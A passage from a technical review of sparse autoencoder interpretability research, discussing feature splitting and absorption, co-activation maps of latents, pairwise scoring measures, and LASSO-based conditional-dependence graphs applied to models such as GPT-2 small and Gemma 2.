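Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Designs that train nested dictionaries reduce absorption but tend to hedge more, because their inner dictionaries are small. Hedging can distort a map of similar directions by letting correlations in the text affect the decoder vectors. Two latents may become more similar because both contain part of a third feature that often occurs with each of them, even if all three features have perpendicular directions in the network.

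### Breaking latents into smaller parts

If larger SAEs mostly rearranged the same information, their latents should be expressible in terms of latents from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents. They first moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether reconstruction improved.

Some latents in the larger SAE had a decoder vector unlike any in the smaller SAE. Adding them to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it had missed information. Others closely resembled latents already in the smaller SAE, and adding them usually made the reconstruction worse because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Replacing the existing latents with the similar ones avoided this problem. Some of these similar latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they are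 composites of those latents.

The researchers then trained a meta-SAE, an SAE that reconstructs the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to represent each of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

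Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

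The result is weaker evidence about the model's own units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the meta-latents don't capture much of what distinguishes the latents. The decomposition also cannot be used to distinguish composition from absorption. An absorbed "short" latent contains the "starts with S" direction in the same way that the Einstein latent contains the direction for a capital E, and in both cases the model could have a separate feature for the specific word or person. The experiment does show that one latent can share parts with several unrelated groups, so a tree that gives each latent a single parent would omit most of these relations.

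### A null result on nested features

These explanations assume that an SAE's latents at least roughly match the features or simple combinations of them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found conditions where they do not. The experiment follows a design from Lionel Levine's research agenda on when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges a parent with its child.

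The data contain 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature is a child that can occur only with its parent, so each of these pairs forms the simplest possible tree. The full experiment varies this fraction, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size over 165 settings. Recovery means that every feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A merge means that some latent is very close to a combination of two features but matches neither.

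Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under the exact protocol, covering ten settings, and another 3,300 with a faster, more common training method, covering all 165 settings. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. In the first 200, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best-matching latent for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the latents were active 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. Doubling the training time in one setting barely changed this similarity.

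The null result doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless. The SAEs did about as badly when no pairs were nested, so they were already failing for some other reason. Nesting also cut the child's frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024, so the design cannot separate the effect of dependence from that of rarity. Crowding is one likely reason the result differs from that of the earlier toy experiment. Plascencia's inputs contained an average of four to eight features in 64 dimensions, while those of Chanin and colleagues averaged 0.4 features in 50 dimensions, and the features were all perpendicular.

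It is also unclear whether published SAEs are in the same condition. In the ten settings under the exact protocol, the average latent was active on 23% to 48% of inputs, a far larger share than in the SAE that Li and colleagues studied. The experiment does show that training may not reach a solution even if that solution has a low loss. Levine's agenda includes a proof that, for two nested features, the best possible dictionary contains a merged latent, but Plascencia found no merged latents even when every pair of features was nested.

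### Is splitting a defect or evidence of hierarchy?

On one reading, splitting is a defect of the SAE. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to applying the sparsity penalty to each input separately. The loss doesn't require an SAE to represent the same property with the same latent on different inputs, so the SAE can use whichever latent gives the lowest loss on each one. This fits the finding that splitting and absorption depend on L0 and dictionary size, properties of the SAE that can change while the model stays the same.

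Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, make the dependence on the penalty exact for an idealized case. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are present together, each with direction $p + \alpha r_i$, where $p$ and all the $r_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Using a latent for each child costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent, and leaves no error. Using a single parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent alone is cheaper when

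$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. The same features yield child latents when the penalty is below this threshold and a parent latent when it is above. Zhang and colleagues call the second outcome absorption too, although here the child latents disappear and the parent latent remains.

On the other reading, splitting is evidence that the model has a hierarchy. The narrower latents usually make sense as special cases of the broad one, and in the toy experiment absorption appeared only when one feature depended on another. Some results in *HiPACE* support this reading. The paper took families of related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and compared how well decoder vectors in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, matched a family's shared direction with how well they matched the directions of its members.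 The formula predicts that the difference shrinks as the threshold rises. On word families not used to develop the measure, the correlation between the difference and the threshold was −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, and random groupings of words did not reproduce it.

This evidence needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues developed the successful measure after a different test, which they had registered in advance, failed. That test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, which they attributed mostly to differences in family size. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also changed the output by the same amount as adding the child direction. The experiment supports a shared direction for each family, but not a parent feature with an effect of its own.

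A feature that needs more than one dimension can also split, even without a defect in training or a hierarchy in the model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such a feature must split if the reconstruction has to be accurate and the SAE can use fewer latents at once than the feature has dimensions. Suppose a feature is a position on a circle of radius 1, as with the months of the year, and only one latent may be active. The largest squared error is 0.5 with four evenly spaced latents and 0.07 with twelve. A larger dictionary therefore divides the circle into smaller arcs, which look like more specific concepts although the circle has no levels.

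*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a design that groups latents into blocks so that one block can represent a multidimensional feature. Features still split, almost always across two blocks that captured nearly perpendicular parts of the feature. Splitting was similar whether the features in the artificial data were correlated or independent, so it is poor evidence of a hierarchy on its own.

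Better evidence would show that several narrow latents contain the same parent direction and that the model uses it in each of them, as the ablation of the "short" latent did for one case. Searching for latents that are active only when a possible parent latent is active will miss children that have absorbed the parent direction, because the parent latent is off when they are active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second condition based on reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues suggest using absorption itself to find these pairs. In the worked example, the parent latent's encoder contains $-c$ but its decoder does not, and this mismatch identifies the child even though the two latents are never active together. Chanin and colleagues caution that an encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons, so a mismatch would only provide a candidate pair to test.

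## Maps built from latents that fire together

The simplest dependency map connects two latents if they are active on the same inputs more often than chance predicts. Building one requires only a record of which latents are active on which inputs, so researchers can make one for any SAE and any text. Published maps of this kind follow much the same procedure, but different choices at each step can produce very different maps of the same latents.

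### From activations to groups

1. Run the language model on a corpus and record the activation of every latent on every token.
2. Convert each activation to "active" or "inactive". Anything above zero could count as active, but a higher cutoff removes weak, noisy activations. Li and colleagues used a cutoff of 1. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who mapped latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in 2024, used 1.5 for GPT-2 small.
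3. Choose what counts as one input, such as a token, a sentence or a longer block of text. For each pair of latents, count the inputs on which both are active.
4. Convert the counts to scores that allow for how often each latent is active by itself. Otherwise the most frequent latents would have the strongest edges.
5. Remove edges with low scores.
6. Search the remaining graph for groups.

Network scientists call the last step community detection. In its simplest version, every connected piece of the graph is a group. Spectral clustering, a more elaborate version, positions the nodes so that strongly connected ones are close together, then divides them into however many groups the researcher chose in advance.

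The choice of input in the third step has a large effect. The average latent in the SAE that Li and colleagues studied is active on about one token in 400. If its activations were spread evenly through the text, it would be active at least once in 47% of 256-token blocks. Two unrelated latents like this would then both be active in 22% of blocks, but on only one token in 160,000.

### Scoring a pair of latents

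Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of inputs on which latents A and B are active, and let $p_{AB}$ be the share on which both are. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

It is 1 if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs and 0 if they are independent. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed rate of co-activation with the rate that chance predicts:

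$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p_{AB}}{p_A\,p_B}$$

It is also 0 for independent latents. It rises by 1 each time the observed rate doubles, and it is minus infinity if the latents are never active together.

The two scores differ in how they depend on the frequency of rare latents. In the earlier absorption example, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, which gives a phi of 0.40 and a PMI of 2. If the child is present on only 0.1% of inputs, phi falls to 0.05, but PMI is still 2. Phi can reach 1 only when both latents are equally frequent, so a rare child gets a low phi even if it never occurs without the parent.

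PMI has the opposite problem, because it can give a very high score to a single coincidence. If two latents are each active on 10 tokens in a million and share one of them, their PMI is 13.3 and their phi is 0.1. Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens, and always together, have a PMI of only 3.3 but a phi of 1. A map based on PMI therefore needs a minimum number of coincidences for each edge. Phi can also fail this way in the extreme case, since two latents that are each active once, on the same token, have a phi of 1.

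Phi is also poor at showing that rare latents exclude each other. If two latents are each active on one token in 400 and never on the same token, their phi is −0.0025, close to the value of 0 for independent latents.

Li and colleagues compared phi with four other scores. The table shows phi, PMI and these four scores for the same example, first for the true features and then for the latents after absorption.

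| Score | Formula | True features | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | as above | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| PMI | as above | 2 | minus infinity |
| Jaccard similarity | $p_{AB}/(p_A + p_B - p_{AB})$ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dice coefficient | $2p_{AB}/(p_A + p_B)$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | $p_{AB}/\min(p_A, p_B)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Simple matching | $1 - p_A - p_B + 2p_{AB}$ | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The overlap coefficient is the only measure that gives the true features a perfect score, because it divides the frequency with which both features are active by the frequency of the rarer feature. Simple matching counts inputs where neither latent is active as agreement, so it gives a score of 0.995 to two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 400.

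After absorption, the map shows the parent and child latents as mutually exclusive with any score, even though the child implies the parent in the model. Counting over longer blocks of text may restore the edge, since a passage where the child fires probably also has the parent firing elsewhere. But that edge is evidence that the two latents belong to the same kind of passage, not that one implies the other.

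### Families with a parent

Some researchers have tried to infer a hierarchy directly from co-activation. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for "feature families", each with one general parent and several specific children. They trained SAEs on embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole abstract, so two latents co-activate when both are active on the same abstract. The SAEs ranged from 3,072 latents, with 16 active on each abstract, to 9,216 latents, with 64 active.

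O'Neill and colleagues kept only the latents whose automatically generated labels predicted their activations well. They divided each co-activation count by the frequency of one of the two latents and removed scores below 0.1. They used the remaining scores as edges to build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents without loops and has the highest possible total score. They pointed each edge from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. Each latent with no edge pointing to it formed a family with all the latents below it. They then removed the parents and repeated the process so that smaller and overlapping families could appear.

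Families typically had five to seven members, and 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family with a reliable label. In the smallest astrophysics SAE, children were active with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other. For computer science, this ratio was 2.4 in the smallest SAE and 1.2 in the largest. A parent whose children are mutually exclusive, such as a broad research field with separate topics, should have a high ratio.

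However, a spanning tree has the shape of a tree whatever the data, and nearly every edge gets a direction because one latent in a pair is nearly always more frequent than the other. The ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how frequent the latents are. If one latent is active on 15% of abstracts and several others on 1.5% each, all independently, then by chance the common latent is active on 15% of the abstracts that activate a given rare latent. That is enough to pass the 0.1 threshold if the researchers divide by the rarer latent's frequency. Each rare latent also occurs with the common one ten times as often as with another rare one, so these independent latents look like a family.

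A test for a real parent would check that each child is almost never active without it, and a threshold of 0.1 is far too low for this. The families did have some practical use. When O'Neill and colleagues lowered the activations of a whole family in a search query, the change in the search results was easier to identify than when a language model rewrote the query to reduce the same topic. Raising a family's activations did not have this advantage.

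### What clusters of latents represent

Clarke and colleagues counted two latents as co-active when both fired on the same token, and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity. They raised the score threshold for edges until no connected piece of the graph had more than 200 latents. This left many latents with no edges, and the researchers treated each remaining piece as a cluster. Many pairs of latents fired together less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together more often.

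One cluster of latents in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. A central latent, or hub, is active in all of these expressions and in this case behaves like a parent. The other latents, or spokes, correspond to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of", and their relative strengths represent amounts in between. For "many of", the "some of" latent is more active than the "all of" latent, while for "almost all of", the "all of" latent is more active.

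A cluster for days of the week in GPT-2 small also has a hub and spokes, with each of the seven spokes responding to one day. The hub activates when there is no space before the day's name, so it marks how the day is written rather than representing days in general. A day with a space before it activates its spoke without the hub. A graph with a hub and spokes is therefore not enough to show a hierarchy, even though it looks like one.

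The latents for days of the week also provide the best reason in this work for studying latents in groups. The hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, and researchers can see its role only by comparing its activations with those of the spokes. This case was an exception, since most of the latents that Clarke and colleagues examined could be interpreted individually.

Co-activation can also reflect ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, a cluster of five latents responds to the word "how". Some are active when it asks a question, as in "How did you guys meet?", and others when it expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". For "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement, the activation is split among several latents. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. If so, an edge between two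 latents can mean that the model is unsure which of two properties applies. The model may instead have a single representation for the ambiguous phrase, which the SAE can reconstruct only by combining the latents it has. Counting co-activations cannot distinguish these explanations.

Some clusters also lack obvious members. A cluster for number words in Gemma 2 2B covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The SAE has a latent for "one", and its decoder vector matches the direction for number words more closely than any other latent's, but it rarely fires with the others. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause. In GPT-2 small, the latent for May is also missing from a cluster for the months. A map of co-activation can therefore leave out a closely related latent because of how the SAE divides features among its latents.

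These examples came from a search for interpretable clusters, so they show that such clusters exist but not how common they are. For Gemma 2 2B, the search covered clusters of five to seven latents, and Clarke and colleagues found these generally harder to interpret than the clusters in GPT-2 small.

### The effect of dictionary size

Clusters depend on the SAE as well as on the structure of the model. Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 49,152 latents. In the larger SAEs, pairs of latents were active together less often, clusters were smaller, and a smaller share of latents belonged to any cluster. In Gemma 2 2B, lowering L0 also made clusters smaller. In an SAE with an L0 of 22 instead of 80, the cluster for "of" remained, but its categories were more distinct, with less mixing between the latents.

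Clarke and colleagues think that small SAEs have to combine general latents because they don't have room for specific ones. If a larger SAE has a single latent for "red circle", the edge between "red" and "circle" disappears from the map, although the model hasn't changed. They raise the same possibility for a cluster of five latents that together track a character's position in a web address. A larger SAE might have a latent for each position, in which case the cluster would not show that the model itself combines several features to represent position.

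Part of the decline in co-activation follows arithmetically from the larger dictionaries. The number of latents active on each token levels off at about 30 in GPT-2 small. If 30 latents are active on every token, a random pair from a dictionary of 49,152 fires together about 4,100 times less often than a random pair from a dictionary of 768. The raw rate of co-activation therefore has to fall, whether or not latents become more independent. Pairs that co-activate more than expected also became less common, which is more informative. The shrinking clusters are harder to interpret because the researchers limited the largest cluster to 200 latents in every SAE, so the threshold for an edge could differ between SAEs.

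### Whether latents that fire together point the same way

Li and colleagues tested whether grouping latents by co-activation gives groups that match those from decoder vectors. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B. They took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each document and counted two latents as active together if both were active in the same block. They then applied spectral clustering to the co-activation scores. They called the resulting groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, where neurons with similar functions are often close together.

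With the number of lobes set to two, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer text, mainly scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five scores.

To compare the lobes with the decoder vectors, they grouped the latents again using only cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on held-out latents. Phi gave the best match on both measures. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of one grouping. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random decoder vectors.

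These figures rule out chance, but they don't show the match is close. With 16,000 latents, agreement between shuffled groupings varies very little, so even modest agreement can be many standard deviations above the shuffled average.

The match also has several possible causes. Prieto and colleagues found that compression alone can give similar directions to words that often occur together, and hedging can have a similar effect on an SAE's decoder vectors. Neither would require the model to use a lobe as a unit. However, Li and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder vectors had higher phi scores than random pairs, and that the difference was larger in layer 12 than in layer 0. The text alone cannot easily explain the larger difference in layer 12, because both layers process the same kind of text. The model's processing between the two layers may explain it, although the two SAEs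 could also differ for other reasons. Li and colleagues did not claim to know why the structure forms.

### How much comes from the text

The text alone can produce a strong edge between two latents, as in the earlier example of flour and ovens. Suppose 1% of a corpus consists of recipes. Within recipes, the latents for flour and ovens are each active on 2% of tokens, independently, and neither is active elsewhere. Across the corpus, the two are active on the same token 100 times as often as they would be by chance, which gives a PMI of 6.6 but a phi of only 0.02. If the researcher counts over blocks of 256 tokens instead, both latents are active in nearly every recipe block, and phi rises to 0.99.

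In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) mapped the latents active on a biology textbook. They started with SAEs of about 65,000 latents for two neighboring layers of Gemma 2 2B. They removed latents for punctuation, general vocabulary and other properties unrelated to biology by comparing activations on the biology text with activations on history and geology textbooks. An automated review then checked whether each remaining latent represented a concept that was visible in its example sentences and distinctive of biology.

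Winnicki and colleagues counted a latent as present in a sentence if it passed its own threshold, and as present in a paragraph or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. They scored pairs of latents by Jaccard similarity and kept each latent's strongest edges. They then measured the share of total edge weight that connected latents occurring mainly in the same chapter. For the same latents and text, this share was 87% when they counted over sentences, 81% over paragraphs, 58% over subchapters and 23% over whole chapters. Counting over whole chapters loses most of the structure because latents from different topics can appear somewhere in the same chapters.

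The map clearly recovers the organization of the book when the unit is small, but this is weak evidence about the organization of the model. Chapters of a textbook have different vocabularies, so a graph of the book's words, made without a language model, would probably recover the chapters too. The selection of latents also favored those concentrated in particular parts of the book, which makes the map more likely to match the chapters.

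Wording alone can connect two latents. For example, a latent for "yellow" and a latent for "national park" had an edge mainly because of sentences about Yellowstone. Winnicki and colleagues noticed this because they labeled each edge using sentences where both latents were present and sentences where only one was. Such labels can identify misleading edges, but they do not change the map's structure.

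Technical details of the text can have an even larger effect. Clarke and colleagues found that many latents in Gemma 2 2B were active on the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This produced so many strong edges that their method needed a very high threshold to keep clusters small, so they had to exclude special tokens from the counts.

A stricter test would shuffle each latent's activations among the tokens within each document. This preserves how often each latent is active in each document, and so most of the effect of topic, but removes any tendency for two latents to be active on the same token. In the recipe example, the number of coincidences would stay about the same, which would show that the edge is entirely due to topic. For the hub and spokes in the "of" cluster, the number should fall sharply, because those latents respond to the same word. A pair that passes this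 test may still reflect a property of individual words in the text, such as the space before a day's name. Comparing the map with one made from the words themselves, or from an SAE for an untrained model, would help show what the trained model adds.

### Groups that any graph would give

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the graph has clear boundaries, so the groups might not be meaningful even if every edge is. Li and colleagues obtained both two and three lobes from the same scores, so the number of lobes is not a finding about the model.

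Their test against random directions also doesn't show that the lobes are distinct. Suppose latents vary gradually, with no gap, from those most active on code to those most active on conversation, and their decoder vectors vary in the same way. Dividing the latents in half by co-activation would then give nearly the same two groups as dividing them in half by direction. The match would be far above chance, even though the boundary between the groups would be arbitrary.

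Stable groups can also be uninformative. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) made a graph for each of 2,048 latents in GPT-2 small. The nodes were tokens that often appeared near the latent's strong activations, and edges connected tokens that appeared near each other. They sorted the latents into ten clusters by the similarity of their graphs. To evaluate the clusters, they labelled each latent by the kind of characters in its tokens, such as letters or symbols, and measured purity, the share of latents whose label was the most common in their cluster.

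Purity was 0.760 for the graphs and 0.854 for a simpler method that compared how often each token appeared. About 75% of the latents had the label "symbolic", so putting every latent in one cluster would give a purity of 0.754. Repeating the clustering from ten random starting points barely changed the result, but this only shows that the algorithm is consistent. The graphs produced one cluster of mostly letter latents, and that cluster disappeared when Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed the edges. The simpler method separated those latents more cleanly. Its letter clusters had an average purity of 0.749, compared with 0.516 for the graphs.

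Researchers can check a map of co-activation by applying the same clustering to a graph made from activations shuffled within documents. Groups that are just as distinct in the shuffled graph reflect topics or the clustering method. To establish a boundary between two groups, researchers would also have to show that fewer latents lie between them than a gradual change would produce.

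## Maps built from conditional dependence

Two latents can be active together simply because both depend on a third, as the latents for flour and ovens depend on the one for recipes in the earlier example. A map of conditional dependence is meant to leave out the edge between two such latents by taking the other latents into account.

### Removing indirect correlations

The partial correlation of B and C given A is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each the part that A predicts linearly:

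$$r_{BC\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BC} - r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{AC}^2)}}$$

Suppose the latents for flour and ovens each have a correlation of 0.6 with a latent for "is a recipe", and a correlation of 0.36 with each other. The partial correlation between flour and ovens, controlling for the recipe latent, is then $(0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6)/0.64 = 0$. A map of correlations would connect all three latents, while a map of partial correlations would have no edge between flour and ovens.

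Conditioning can also create an edge, as in the earlier example of capital letters. If B and C are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.6 with A, their partial correlation given A is −0.56.

With more than three variables, the partial correlations given all the others come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, also called the precision matrix. If $K$ is this inverse, the partial correlation of variables $i$ and $j$ is $-K_{ij}/\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$. The two matrices therefore have zeros in the same places, as *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models* (2016) points out. For the recipe example, with the variables in the order A, B, C:

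$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.36 \\ 0.6 & 0.36 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.13 & -0.94 & -0.94 \\ -0.94 & 1.56 & 0 \\ -0.94 & 0 & 1.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the variables are jointly Gaussian (normal), a zero in $K$ means that two variables are independent given the rest. For other distributions, it means only that neither variable improves a linear prediction of the other that already uses the rest.

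Lake and colleagues describe an edge in such a graph as a path of direct dependence, but whether a dependence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If an SAE has no latent for recipes, the edge between flour and ovens remains. A poor recipe latent only weakens the edge. For example, if the latent is a noisy copy of the recipe feature, with a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation between flour and ovens is 0.17 instead of 0.

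### One regression per variable

With more variables than observations, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso*, avoided the problem by running a separate regression for each variable. For variable $a$, the method chooses the coefficients $\theta_b$ of all the other variables to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{ta} - \sum_{b \neq a}\theta_b\,x_{tb}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{b \neq a}|\theta_b|$$

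where $x_{ta}$ is the value of variable $a$ in observation $t$. The first term is the prediction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a regression with this penalty is called a LASSO. The predictors that keep a nonzero coefficient are the neighbors of $a$ in the graph. Without the penalty, and with unlimited data, the coefficient of $b$ would be $-K_{ab}/K_{aa}$, so the method looks for the zeros of the precision matrix without inverting anything.

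In the recipe example, the true coefficients for predicting flour are 0.6 for "is a recipe" and 0 for ovens. Suppose the correlation between flour and ovens in a sample happens to be 0.38 instead of 0.36. Ordinary regression then gives ovens a coefficient of 0.03, which would count as an edge. The LASSO with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives exactly 0 for ovens and 0.5 for "is a recipe". The penalty also shrinks real coefficients, so it can remove weak but real edges.

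When two variables are each regressed on all the others, the coefficient linking them may be nonzero in one regression and zero in the other. A strict rule keeps an edge only if both coefficients are nonzero, and a looser rule requires only one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 1,000 variables with 1,747 true edges and 600 observations. With either rule, the method found 1,109 of the true edges, missing over a third, and added only two false ones.

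This accuracy depends on $\lambda$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions can select the wrong neighbors even with unlimited data, because it includes irrelevant variables. Cross-validation, a common way to set $\lambda$, estimates this value. *Enhancing comorbidity network inference with risk-enriched health trajectories embedding* (2026), which maps dependencies between diseases, suggests using cross-validation to set $\lambda$. *A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets* (2026) found eight edges among 26 genes with a method that limits false discoveries, while some methods without such a limit gave much denser graphs. The sparsity of a map therefore depends partly on how its makers set the penalty.

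Researchers had used this kind of regression on neural networks before applying it to SAEs. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) used it to predict an image classifier's score for one category from its scores for just a few others, with little loss of accuracy.

### A map of Gemma 2 27B

A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs, too many for a full regression on every latent. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a shorter procedure:

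1. Run the model on random passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and record the activations of the latents.
2. Screen the pairs. Compute their correlations, test which are significant with a procedure that limits the expected share of false positives, and keep the strongest candidates for each latent.
3. Run a LASSO regression of each latent on its candidates, trying a range of values for $\lambda$.
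4. Keep an edge only if both regressions give it a nonzero coefficient.
5. Repeat the procedure on 30 random samples. For each one, also run it on a copy with each latent's activations shuffled separately, which removes any real dependence.
6. Count how many of the 30 repeats contain each edge, and compare the totals with those for the shuffled copies.

The largest model in the experiment was Gemma 2 27B, with a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 10. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-27B* page lists it as a residual stream SAE. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

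| Repeats that contain the edge | Edges found | Expected by chance | Estimated share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

An edge that appears in only one of the 30 repeats is almost certainly noise, but most edges that appear in two are better than chance. The researcher allowed up to 10% false edges and therefore kept the 57,047 that appeared at least twice. The resulting map is very sparse, averaging fewer than one edge per latent. Its edges are less repeatable than the low error rate suggests, because 73% appeared in fewer than five repeats.

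The researcher looked more closely at the 302 edges that appeared in all 30 repeats, which connect 227 latents. The largest connected piece has 98 latents, and the rest form small separate groups. A random graph with 227 nodes and 302 edges would have about 90% of its nodes in one piece, so this map is more divided than a random one. Some of the division is uninteresting, however, because most of the small groups are near-duplicate latents with similar decoder vectors.

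Several of the small groups make sense linguistically. One group of nine latents covers possessive pronouns and some of their context, and another of nine covers forms of "to be" with descriptive context. Smaller groups cover "has been", negations such as "didn't", and "which", "who" and "that" followed by verbs.

The large piece is less clear. Community detection divided it into groups such as proper names and phrases of the form "the" plus a noun, but many of these groups contain a latent that does not fit. Two catch-all groups mix technical jargon, legal language, code and formal names. Many of the smaller groups are incoherent, though one covers the number 2 as a prefix in different contexts. These judgments come from one person reading the latents, so they are weak evidence that the groups are meaningful.

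Edge strength was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of decoder vectors. Li and colleagues found that latents grouped by co-activation tend to have similar directions, but they compared a few very large groups, such as code and ordinary English, whereas each edge in this map links a single pair of latents. Conditioning may also remove much of the broad correlation by topic that defines those groups.

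### The same method on two corpora

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a similar procedure but screens pairs of latents by their support, the inputs on which each is active. It applies the method to Gemma Scope SAEs on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, a collection of biology text. According to its abstract, neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw activation correlation explains the graphs well, and many latents have neighbors with related meanings. The edges therefore seem to contain information that maps built from those two measures lack.

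The abstract calls the graphs "dataset-conditioned", and some of their structure appears on only one corpus. An edge that appears only in biology text may reflect how biologists write, much as the co-activation map of Winnicki and colleagues recovered the chapters of a textbook. It may also be missing from the other graph because the latents were active too rarely in that corpus. If a latent is active on one biology token in 1,000 but one web token in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 tokens from each corpus contains about 200 activations in the biology text and only two in the web text, which is too few for any method to find the latent's edges. A fair comparison would include only latents active often enough in both corpora.

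Edges that appear in both corpora are better candidates for structure in the model or the SAE, since they do not depend on one topic. They can still come from the text, because biology papers and web pages share English grammar. The groups for possessive pronouns and "to be" reflect this shared grammar and would probably appear in any large sample of English prose.

Estimating the two graphs separately also makes them look more different than they are, because a weak edge may pass the threshold in one sample but not the other. A possible remedy is the joint graphical lasso, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists among its references. This method estimates graphs for several classes of data together and can penalize differences between the graphs, so that a difference remains only where the data support it.

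### How false edges survive

SAE activations are far from Gaussian. In the Gemma 2 27B run, the average latent was inactive on 99.9% of tokens. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their method on non-Gaussian data by adding a small amount of noise with occasional extreme values. The share of false edges under the strict rule rose only from 4.8% to 5.2%, but that noise departs from the Gaussian assumption much less than variables that are nearly always zero do.

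Combinations of properties can produce false edges. Suppose two independent latents are each active half the time. Two others, B and C, can be active only when both of the first two are, and each then has an independent 50% chance of being active. B and C are therefore independent given the first two latents. Yet their partial correlation is 0.2, because a linear regression adds up the effects of the first two latents and cannot represent the requirement that both be active. The LASSO could therefore keep an edge between B and C. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that some latents behave roughly like logical combinations of latents in the previous layer, and that many latents carry over from one layer to the next. A combination and the latents it combines may well appear in the same map.

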